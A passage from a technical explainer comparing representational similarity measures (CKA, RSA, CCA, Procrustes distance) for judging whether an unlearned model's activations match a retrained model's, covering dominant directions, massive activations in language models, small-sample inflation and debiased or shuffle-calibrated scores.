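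*POUR* adopts CKA for its claimed robustness to random initialisation, rotation and rescaling. The claim about initialisation is too strong, because CKA removes only the part of the difference between two training runs that amounts to a rotation, a uniform scaling or a shift.

CKA can also fall because of differences that have no effect on what a model computes. This is true of our example if the next layer compensates for the doubling. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can share the same essential features and still have a linear CKA below 1, because scaling or duplicating a feature changes how much it contributes. Replacing X's first unit with four identical copies would produce the same table of inner products as doubling its activations.

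Kernel CKA replaces the inner products with another measure of similarity between inputs, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the Euclidean distance between two rows and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The evaluator centres both tables by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average, then takes their cosine as before. With σ equal to each model's median distance, the example scores 0.92. This is higher than its linear CKA score because the kernel compresses large distances, including the one between photographs 1 and 2 in Y.

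Setting σ to a fraction of the median distance also makes the score unaffected by uniform scaling, unlike using a fixed σ. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. Either kernel can be used with a debiased estimator when there are few inputs compared with units.

### When RSA and CKA coincide

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes RSA and linear CKA as closely related. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives the exact conditions under which they are the same. The starting point is that we can write a squared Euclidean distance in terms of inner products:

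*d*²(*i*, *j*) = K(*i*, *i*) + K(*j*, *j*) − 2K(*i*, *j*)

Here K is the table of inner products. The first two terms depend on only one photograph each, so subtracting row and column averages removes them. This leaves the centred table of inner products multiplied by −2, which doesn't affect the cosine because the factor is the same for both models. RSA therefore equals linear CKA if the evaluator uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the whole table by rows and columns, and compares the two models' centred tables by their cosine.

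In our example, the cosine between the raw distance tables is 0.90. After centring by row and column averages, it is 0.86, the same as linear CKA. The usual Pearson version gives 0.56 because it subtracts one overall average instead and leaves out the zeros on the diagonal.

The two scores can differ much more than that. Suppose one model places three photographs along a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. Linear CKA is 0. The cosine between the uncentred distance tables is 1/3, which according to Williams is the lowest possible value for three points in two dimensions. Pearson RSA is −1, because the pair farthest apart in the first model coincides in the second. RSA and CKA scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator has used the matching version of RSA.

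### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA first finds two weighted sums, one of X's units and one of Y's, that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until one model has no independent directions left. The overall score is usually the average of the ρ values or of their squares.

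We can compute the canonical correlations without a search. We replace each matrix's columns with uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space, and call the results Q_X and Q_Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions. In our example, we only need to divide each column by its length. This turns X and Y into the same matrix, with columns (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), so every canonical correlation is 1.

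CCA gives a score of 1 to any two representations related by an invertible linear map, including rotations and maps that stretch some directions more than others. The main argument for ignoring such maps is that a linear layer that follows can undo them. But if an edit shrinks the direction that separates cats from other animals to a thousandth of its original size, every canonical correlation with the original model is still 1. This is correct in the sense that a probe could recover the direction by scaling it up again, but it doesn't show that the edited network now hardly uses that direction.

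In real activations, a direction that small would also be hard to distinguish from noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix has directions that differ greatly in size.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is an attempt to make the score more stable by giving more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the activations:

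PWCCA = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the *i*th weighted sum of X's units, xⱼ is the column for X's unit *j*, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The example still scores 1, since any weighted average of ones is 1. The weights come only from X, so swapping the two models can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute values over X's units, which changes when we rotate X. The PWCCA score between an edited model and a retrained one can therefore depend on an arbitrary arrangement of units. Kornblith and colleagues removed the asymmetry by adding the scores from both directions, but this doesn't fix the rotation problem.

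### Why CCA fails when units outnumber inputs

Suppose we had only the first three photographs. In a layer with two units, their activations are the corners of a triangle. A linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA would give a perfect score to any two models whose three points don't lie on a line. The same is true of four photographs and three units, provided the four points don't lie in a plane. In general, every canonical correlation is 1 when each layer has at least *n* − 1 units for *n* inputs and its centred activations have rank *n* − 1.

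With 500 cat photographs and the 512 units of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer, CCA would typically give an edited model, a retrained one and a table of random numbers the same perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the problem isn't specific to CCA. If two matrices both have as many independent directions as inputs, some invertible map turns one into the other, so any score unaffected by such maps must treat them as identical.

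The problem persists even with almost twice as many inputs as units. For two unrelated sets of random activations with 512 units each, the expected mean squared canonical correlation on 1,000 photographs is 512/999, or about 0.51. An evaluator would need many thousands of photographs to bring this value close to zero, and forget sets are often smaller than that.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten small image networks that differed only in their starting weights. They checked how often the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 10.6% for mean squared CCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. CCA did much better on translation networks, for which they had about 76,000 tokens. Depending on which step within the layer they recorded, CCA was right 88% to 95% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%. CCA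 may therefore be reasonable when inputs are plentiful, but an evaluator with a few hundred forget records should avoid it.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the most direct of these measures. The evaluator centres both matrices, divides each by its overall length ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible (reflections are also allowed), and adds up the squared differences that remain. The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits XᵀY into two rotations, U and V, and a set of stretches, Σ. Rotating X by UVᵀ gives the closest fit. The squared distance is then

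*d*² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖)

where ‖M‖∗ is the sum of M's singular values. In our example, XᵀY has singular values of 4 and 2, which add up to 6, and the lengths are 2 and √10. The squared distance is 2 − 12/(2√10), or 0.10. The scale runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for activations with nothing in common.

If one model has fewer units than the other, the evaluator can add columns of zeros to make the widths equal. If the matrices store inputs as columns, the product must be XYᵀ instead of XᵀY. Ding and colleagues use this layout but incorrectly print the product as XᵀY.

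The distance has the same invariances as linear CKA if the evaluator centres and normalises first. Klabunde and colleagues define it without those steps, so their table of measures lists it as changing under shifts and uniform scaling. They also use the square root, which is 0.32 in our example, whereas Ding and colleagues report the squared distance. Papers don't always state which one they use.

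The square root is useful because it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. If the original model is 0.5 from the retrained model and the edit moved it by only 0.1, the edited model must be at least 0.4 from the retrained one. An evaluator who knows how far apart original and retrained models usually are can sometimes rule out a successful edit without retraining on that particular retain set.

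Procrustes distance and CKA both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, but Procrustes distance uses their sum, while CKA uses the sum of their squares. Directions with large singular values therefore dominate CKA more than they dominate Procrustes distance.

Both measures can miss a difference in how two networks solve a problem. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) trained small networks to sort points on a square into classes. Networks with small starting weights learned to squeeze the points towards the centres of their classes, while networks with large starting weights stayed close to their random initial state. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes. A measure of how each network stretched the space around each input clearly distinguished them, but it requires access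 to the network itself as well as its activations.

### Why the answers differ

The example's four main scores are easier to interpret next to a second case, in which we leave X's first unit alone and shrink its second unit to a thousandth of its size:

| Measure | First unit doubled | Second unit shrunk to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.71 |
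| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.10 | 0.58 |

CCA rescales every direction to the same size before comparing them, so neither change affects its score. Procrustes allows rotation but not stretching, so it counts any remaining stretching as a difference. Linear CKA compares inner products, so doubling a unit's values multiplies its contribution by four. It still reaches 0.71 when one of the two units' values are almost zero, because the other unit's contribution is unchanged. RSA is lower because it depends on which pairs are farther apart than average. In X, photographs 3 and 4 are one of the two most distant pairs, but after either change they are the closest.

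All four are valid, so a score of 0.86 or 0.56 means little without knowing how much scores vary between retrained models on the same measure and inputs. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance seem the best defaults for comparing an edited model with a counterfactual, since both are unaffected by rotation and remain usable with small forget sets. CCA is better for testing whether the same information is linearly available in both models, provided there are enough inputs.

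| Measure | Range | Changes that leave it alone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation | −1 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | Rotation, uniform scaling, a shift common to all inputs | An equal increase in every squared distance, such as uniform memorisation of each record |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | −1 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | The same | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order |
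| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | Rotation, uniform scaling, a common shift | Differences in directions along which activations vary little |
| RBF kernel CKA | 0 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | Rotation, a common shift, and uniform scaling if σ follows the median distance | Differences among inputs that are already far apart, if σ is small |
| Mean CCA | 0 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | Any invertible linear map, a common shift | How strongly each direction is present, and almost everything when units outnumber inputs |
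| Projection-weighted CCA | 0 to 1 (1 is a perfect match) | Uniform scaling, a common shift | How strongly the second model expresses each direction, and almost everything when units outnumber inputs |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after centring and normalising | 0 to 2 (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation, uniform scaling, a common shift | Differences in small directions, though less than linear CKA, and differences in how the network stretches the space around each input |

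## How a few dominant directions decide the score

Linear CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Narrow knowledge, such as the contents of one person's records, probably accounts for very little of that variation. An edited model can therefore score almost 1 against a model never trained on the target content while differing from it in exactly the part the edit was supposed to change. A few unusual inputs can also lower the score when little of importance has changed.

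### Why large variances count so heavily

A principal component is a direction in activation space, and its variance measures how widely the inputs spread along it. Each input has a coordinate on each component, and a component's coordinates form a pattern across the inputs. For instance, animals might have high coordinates and vehicles low ones. Two models can share such a pattern even if their units are different.

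Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write linear CKA in terms of these patterns:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of X's *i*th component and uᵢ is its pattern, scaled to length 1. The symbols μⱼ and wⱼ mean the same for Y. The squared inner product is 1 if two patterns match and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Mean squared CCA adds up the same overlaps without weighting them by variance, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* points out.

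If both models have the same patterns in the same order, only the terms with *i* = *j* remain:

CKA = Σλᵢμᵢ / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμᵢ²)

This is the cosine between two lists of variances. If one component has 100 times the variance of another in both models, it contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator.

Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and fifty with a variance of 1 each, and an edit deletes all fifty. This removes a third of the total variance, but the CKA between the layer before and after is 100/√10,050, or about 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.37 on its scale from 0 to 2. If the edit deletes only one of the fifty directions, CKA is 0.99995.

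When an edit only deletes directions, CKA equals √(1 − *q*), where *q* is the deleted directions' share of the sum of squared variances. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√(1 − *p*), where *p* is their share of the total variance. The fifty small directions have a *p* of 33% but a *q* of 0.5%. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) similarly found that when one component of a neural dataset was perturbed at a time, CKA depended on the square of that component's variance, while the fraction inside the Procrustes formula depended on the variance itself.

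Removing narrow content can barely change the score even when no direction dominates. Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer represents its classes as tight, equally spaced clusters, so all the directions it uses have equal variance. Deleting the direction of one class lowers CKA to 0.943 with ten classes, 0.995 with 100 and 0.9995 with 1,000. The problem is therefore mildest for benchmarks like CIFAR-10, where the target is one of only ten classes.

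### What this means for a narrow edit

An evaluator has to judge these small drops against the normal variation between retrained models, which is much larger. In Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a freshly retrained model had a CKA of 0.80 with the other retrained models on the forget set. A pure deletion would have to remove 36% of the sum of squared variances to lower CKA to 0.80. Traces of the target content that survive in low-variance directions would be just as hard to detect.

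Traces of training can lie in low-variance directions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two sets of data, one after the other, and found that a linear probe on the model's activations could tell the two sets apart, but that they overlapped completely on the first two principal components. No single component dominated that layer, since the first explained less than 7% of the variance, but the trace was small compared with everything else in it.

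Large changes in behaviour can also coincide with high CKA. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained LLaVA, a model that takes text and images, to unlearn harmful text. The success rate of harmful image prompts fell from 86% to 1%, yet the original and edited models' activations on visual inputs still had a CKA of 0.95. Dominant directions may have kept the score high despite a large change in the activations, but a small change in the right place can also redirect a model's answers.

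*POUR* treats this insensitivity as an advantage. It proves that stretching each direction by a factor close to 1 changes CKA only slightly, and argues that this makes the score stable under the randomness of training. The change is even smaller than its bound suggests. Because CKA is a cosine with a maximum of 1, a stretch ten times smaller lowers it by roughly a hundredth as much. With two directions of equal variance, stretching one by 10% lowers CKA by 0.0045, and stretching it by 1% lowers it by 0.00005. This stability is useful when the stretching is noise, but it also means that CKA barely changes when an edit causes the same stretching.

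### The component deletion test

Ding and colleagues measured the problem in 2021 with the 2018 language model BERT. They recorded the activations of its 768-unit last layer and deleted principal components one after another, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to classify sentence sentiment, to measure how much useful information remained. They also computed the dissimilarity between the reduced activations and the full ones.

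They counted the damage as detectable once the dissimilarity exceeded the average dissimilarity between BERT models trained from different random seeds. This baseline plays the same role as the spread between retrained models in a test of unlearning.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
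| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA fell below its normal level between seeds. Only about 23 of the 768 components were left by then.

Deleting the smallest components first is the order least favourable to CKA, and damage to the largest ones would have changed its score almost immediately. The result still matters for unlearning because we cannot assume that the target content occupies the largest components. Projection-weighted CCA is not necessarily the best choice either, because it rated the same layer in two differently seeded models as less similar than any two layers within one model. It would therefore also make a good edit look very different from a retrained model. Procrustes distance again fell between CKA and projection-weighted CCA, and it performed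 better than CKA in Ding and colleagues' wider benchmarks of component deletion.

### Dominant inputs

A few inputs can also dominate the score, since an input far from all the others creates a direction of high variance by itself. Nguyen and colleagues found this in image networks that were large relative to their training data. When they computed CKA between every pair of layers in such a network, long runs of layers appeared as blocks of almost identical representations.

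In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most photographs had small coordinates on the first component of these layers, but a few had coordinates that were orders of magnitude larger. Those few had similar backgrounds, blue in one training run and white in another. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of photographs with the largest coordinates, the blocks disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

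This would distort a comparison with a retrained model. The edited model would probably inherit the original's strong response to blue backgrounds, while a retrained model might respond strongly to white ones. Their CKA could then be low because of the backgrounds, no matter how well the edit had removed the cats. The backgrounds would also raise the edited model's CKA with the original, adding to the effect of their shared starting weights.

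Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a more general result about moving some of the inputs. They take a copy of an activation matrix and shift a group of its rows farther and farther in one direction. The copy's table of inner products eventually records little except which inputs moved, and linear CKA with the original matrix approaches

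[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs left in place, m is their average activation in the original matrix, and x runs over all of that matrix's centred rows. D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. The direction of the shift doesn't matter.

For ten tight, equally spaced classes, moving the cats away from the rest lowers CKA towards 1/3. Doubling their distance from the average of the other classes lowers it to 0.82, and multiplying that distance by ten lowers it to 0.36. A linear classifier that separated the cats before would still separate them, and their relations to one another would not change. On real CIFAR-10 activations, Davari and colleagues moved whole classes in directions that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although one linear classifier could still label both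 versions with over 90% accuracy.

They also moved a single photograph out of 10,000, which could drive CKA close to 0 too, but only if they moved it very far. An input's contribution to the variance is roughly its squared distance from the mean divided by the number of inputs. To match the variance along a direction, one photograph among 10,000 therefore has to be about 100 times as far from the mean as the typical spread along that direction. With 100 photographs, about ten times is enough, so outliers are a greater danger when the forget set is small.

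Using a radial basis function kernel usually doesn't solve the problem. In a test with two clusters of artificial points, moving one cluster lowered both linear and kernel CKA below 0.2. The kernel score resisted the shift only when the kernel width σ was a fifth of the median distance. At that width, the score is less informative because it depends mainly on very close neighbours.

Unlearning involves shifts like these, although Davari and colleagues caution that many applications may not, and that they don't mean to discredit CKA. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes a language model's activations on the target text towards a fixed random vector. Its main effect on a mixed set of inputs may be one large displacement, and CKA would then be a poor measure of anything else the edit did. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values with almost no loss of accuracy,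 so a high score is weak evidence if a developer has optimised for it.

### Very large activations in language models

Many language models have dominant directions far more extreme than the 100-to-1 example. Their early layers produce very large values in a few units at a few tokens, often the first token. Researchers call these values massive activations and connect them with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention regardless of their content.

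Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. With one row of activations per token, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, its share rose from 5% at the input to 93% by the fourth layer. The share stayed at 4% to 5% in untrained copies of that model, so the dominance comes from training.

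A high CKA score means little when a few directions dominate the variance. If the first component holds 97% of the variance in two models and has the same pattern across tokens in both, the CKA formula gives a score of at least 0.999, even if everything else in the two models is unrelated. An edited model and a retrained one would probably both have huge activations on the first token, and that agreement alone could bring the score close to 1.

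*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of two models that differ greatly in ability. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 24.5% on a set of mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B scored 82.9%. A few units accounted for the high CKA. In each model, the largest average activation of any unit was about 50 times the median.

Not every measurement shows this dominance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components covered 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with massive activations, while in other models it took hundreds. It placed Llama-3-8B in the second group, but Delisle and Tan found a share of 97% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference, since Delisle and Tan's figure fell to 3% when they left out the first token.

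Averaging over tokens, so that each text has one row, doesn't necessarily help. If the first token's activation is 1,000 times the normal size, it adds 20 times the normal size to the average of a 50-token text and 10 times the normal size to the average of a 100-token text. The dominant component would then mostly reflect the length of each text, so it would match between any two models given the same texts. If the texts were all the same length, centring would remove the constant part of what the first token adds. Recording only the last token avoids the problem unless that token also has massive activations.

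Some scores depend on the dominant component by design. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* defines PCA similarity as the cosine between the directions of the first principal component before and after unlearning. In a model with massive activations, this score could stay near 1 after almost any edit that leaves the attention sinks in place.

### Remedies and their costs

The example with one large direction and fifty small ones shows what some of the available remedies achieve:

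| Score | One small direction deleted | All fifty deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.998 |
| Linear CKA without the largest direction | 0.990 | Undefined, as nothing is left |
| Linear CKA after whitening | 0.990 | 0.14 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.007 | 0.37 |

Removing the largest components makes the loss of one small direction about 200 times as visible. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that removing the first component nearly eliminated the block patterns in image networks. The evaluator has to decide how many components to remove, preferably before seeing any scores.

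Leaving the first component out of the comparison means the score no longer covers something the model may need. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component's value with its average while the model was running, Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction error rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats per token, far more than when they removed a random direction. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate average for each position in the text avoided almost all of the damage. The component therefore acts mostly as a fixed signal in those two models, and leaving it out of a comparison loses little. This is less clear for Qwen, whose error was still 4.4 with the positional averages.

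An evaluator can often remove a dominant component by excluding the tokens or photographs that cause it. Dropping the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stayed above 90% in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first token worked only when the software added its usual start marker to each text.

A more general rule excludes activations by size. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan excluded activations more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of them and cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. In a later layer, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed nothing, so the evaluator needs to check the threshold at each layer. All the models must also use the same list of exclusions, or their rows no longer match. The evaluator should report how many forget-set tokens are on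 the list, since excluding them may have removed the evidence.

Recording activations after normalisation can reduce the influence of dominant directions. Many language models rescale each token's activations before the next step uses them, so this easy remedy has a good rationale: the evaluator compares the values the model actually uses. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share was 64% after the last layer but only 6% after the final normalisation. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train compressed language models, avoids activations from before normalisation partly because of such outliers. However, normalisation hides changes in overall size, and a direction that is large at most tokens can still dominate afterwards.

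Dividing each unit by its standard deviation deals with massive activations if they are confined to a few units. But the result depends on how a model's activations are distributed across its units. If two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1, standardising makes their variances equal. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, both units have a variance of 50.5, so standardising scales them equally and the same direction still dominates. Two models that differ only by a rotation could therefore receive a score below 1.

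**Whitening** rescales the principal components instead of the units, so that every component has the same variance. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows why this can help, using a different score that measures how well separate concepts add up to explain a representation. The score was 0.991 for artificial data with no information about one of the two concepts, and fell to 0.564 after whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) suggests that whitening helps with sentence embeddings because it amplifies the low-variance directions where concepts lie.

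However, whitening turns linear CKA into a form of CCA, so the score needs many more inputs than units and ignores how strongly each direction is present. Evaluators can limit this by adding a small constant to each variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan added a ten-thousandth of the largest variance when they tested whitening to prepare activations for autoencoders. When one component holds 99.9% of the variance in a layer with thousands of units, this constant is much larger than the average variance of the other components. The procedure then mainly shrinks the dominant component and keeps the rest roughly in proportion, which is probably better for CKA than full whitening.

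Procrustes distance takes little compute and needs no threshold, so it makes sense to report it alongside CKA. It is not enough for language models with massive activations, because two models that share a component with 97% of the variance and have nothing else in common would have a squared distance of only 0.06. Reporting the distance as an angle makes small differences look larger, but it does the same for differences between retrained models, so it doesn't make an edit easier to detect.

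Restricting the inputs to the forget set makes the principal components describe how the forget records differ from one another, rather than how unrelated inputs vary. This is probably the most useful remedy for narrow content. It doesn't address massive activations, which also occur in forget texts, and it misses any displacement of the whole set. Using fewer inputs also gives outliers more influence and biases ordinary CKA upwards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version for such cases.

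An evaluator can divide the components into bands, such as the first component, the next nine and the rest, and compute a separate CKA for each band instead of discarding the largest components. In the example with all fifty small directions deleted, the first band would have a CKA of 1. The other two bands would together hold 33% of the reference's variance and none of the edited model's, so the damage would be easy to see.

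Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example to follow for this kind of analysis in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They measured how far unlearning moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each principal component, and how much of that movement disappeared when they retrained the model on part of the forgotten material. The activations moved most along the leading components, where retraining often reversed more than 90% of the movement. They moved less along the minor components, but more of that movement survived retraining.

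They then designed an edit that targets the minor components. Adding it to an existing method lowered accuracy after relearning on questions about cyberattacks only from 56% to 52%. It helped more when combined with a technique that filters the training updates, lowering accuracy after relearning from 37% to 32%. This is modest evidence that the minor components affect whether forgetting lasts.

Evaluators should measure each band's change relative to that band's variance, because in Xiao and colleagues' theory the squared movement along a component is roughly proportional to its variance. An edit could therefore change every component by the same percentage and still appear to affect mainly the largest. Their calculation subtracts one model's activations from the other's, which makes sense for an original and its edited version. If a retrained model's units are arranged differently, an evaluator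 would have to rotate the activations into alignment first or use a separate CKA for each band.

Each band needs its own measure of how much scores vary between retrained models, because small components vary more between seeds. Components with similar variances may also swap order from one retrained model to another, so the boundaries between bands should fall where the variances drop sharply. With only a few hundred inputs, the last band may be mostly noise, in which case a low score there would not be evidence against the edit.

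## High scores that do not come from shared learning

Using only a few hundred inputs can also make a score too high. In a wide layer, linear CKA between two tables of unrelated random numbers can be close to 1, and it approaches 0 only with many more inputs than units. Similar inputs and a shared architecture can also raise the score of two networks that have learned nothing in common. An evaluator who doesn't check for these effects may credit an edit for a match that almost any model would have achieved.

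### Why random numbers can score 0.89

Suppose two models each have a layer of *d* units and the evaluator runs *n* inputs through both. Every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Linear CKA is the cosine between the tables of inner products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, so we need the typical size of their entries:

- A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself. It is a sum of *d* squares, so it is about *d*.
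- An off-diagonal entry is a sum of *d* products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0 and its average square is *d*.

For the numerator of the cosine, we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The *n* diagonal entries contribute about *d*² each, or *nd*² in total. The off-diagonal products are positive about as often as negative, so they roughly cancel. The squared length of each table is *nd*² from the diagonal plus about *n*²*d* from the other entries, which makes *nd*(*n* + *d*). Both tables have about the same length, so the product of their lengths is also *nd*(*n* + *d*), and

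CKA ≈ *nd*² / [*nd*(*n* + *d*)] = *d*/(*n* + *d*)

Centring leaves this ratio unchanged. With 500 inputs and 4,096 units, the expected score is 4,096/4,596, or 0.89. With 50,000 inputs it is 0.08.

We can check this against an approximation from the statistics literature that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe quote in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. For layers of equal width, it reduces to *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1), which agrees with our result to three decimal places in both cases. They also compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns, and found that CKA rose as the second matrix became wider. For layers of different widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, the same derivation gives √[*d*₁*d*₂ / ((*n* + *d*₁)(*n* + *d*₂))], which predicts a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71.

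### Small forget sets

The expected scores for unrelated Gaussian activations show how much the size of the forget set matters:

| Inputs | 512 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The forget set of all CIFAR-10 cats has 5,000 training photographs, so similarity scores are only mildly inflated in a ResNet-18's last hidden layer. The inflation can be severe with a small forget set, such as Khan and colleagues' 100 questions, in a language model with thousands of units per layer.

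Inflation also affects models that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, built two sets of activations from a shared random part and separate random parts, so that with unlimited inputs their CKA would be some value *c* below 1. They prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed and the layers get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever *c* is. In this setup, the expected score is roughly

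(*nc* + *d*)/(*n* + *d*)

The measured score is a weighted average of the true similarity, weighted by the number of inputs, and 1, weighted by the number of units. With 500 inputs and 4,096 units, a true similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.95 and a true similarity of 0.8 becomes 0.98. The scores of a poor edit and a good one could therefore differ by only 0.03. Comparing the edited model with several retrained models on the same inputs keeps the evaluator from reading 0.95 as a near-perfect match, but it doesn't widen this gap.

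Collecting more inputs is the best solution if more exist. Rewording 100 questions five times doesn't produce 500 independent inputs, and treating each token of a text as a separate row doesn't make the rows independent either. Recording fewer units is not a good substitute for more inputs. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* shows that sampling a small part of a layer lowers CKA and CCA below their values for the full layer, because the sample's principal components differ from the full layer's.

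### The debiased estimator

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables, since every input is similar to itself in both models. The debiased version of CKA leaves the diagonals out and adjusts the centring to match:

1. Compute each model's table of inner products and set its diagonal to zero.
2. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row divided by *n* − 2 and the sum of its column divided by *n* − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
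3. Take the cosine between the two resulting tables.

Debiased CKA can be negative, and for unrelated activations it averages zero at any width. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size after a random shuffle of one model's inputs as √[2/(*n*(*n* − 3))], which depends only on the number of inputs, *n*. This is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.003 for 500, so the score can distinguish a weak match from chance even with a small forget set.

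Debiased CKA is still unreliable when the sample is tiny. In the earlier example with four photographs, where Y is X with one unit doubled, ordinary CKA is 0.86. The adjusted table for X has −2/3 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 1/3 for the other pairs. The adjusted table for Y has −5/3 and 5/6 in the same places. Each entry is 2.5 times the matching entry for X, so debiased CKA is 1. With four inputs, the typical chance score is 0.71, so a perfect score is no evidence of a match.

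Like RSA, debiased CKA also misses uniform memorisation of each record, because an extra unit for each record changes only the diagonal, which debiased CKA ignores. Ordinary CKA falls slightly, so it makes sense to report it as well when the forget set consists of individual records.

Murphy and colleagues show how much the choice of estimator can affect a conclusion. They compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. The recordings were functional MRI for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose steadily through the layers of both networks, but this is weak evidence that later layers resemble the brain more, because CKA rose in almost the same way after they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the pictures. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled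 scores were equal.

Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and random numbers. On correctly matched data, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and zero for MEG. It also recovered a pattern from earlier research that ordinary CKA had hidden, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any score with a known maximum:

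1. Compute the score on the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the value near the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores. Call it τ.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the result is negative.

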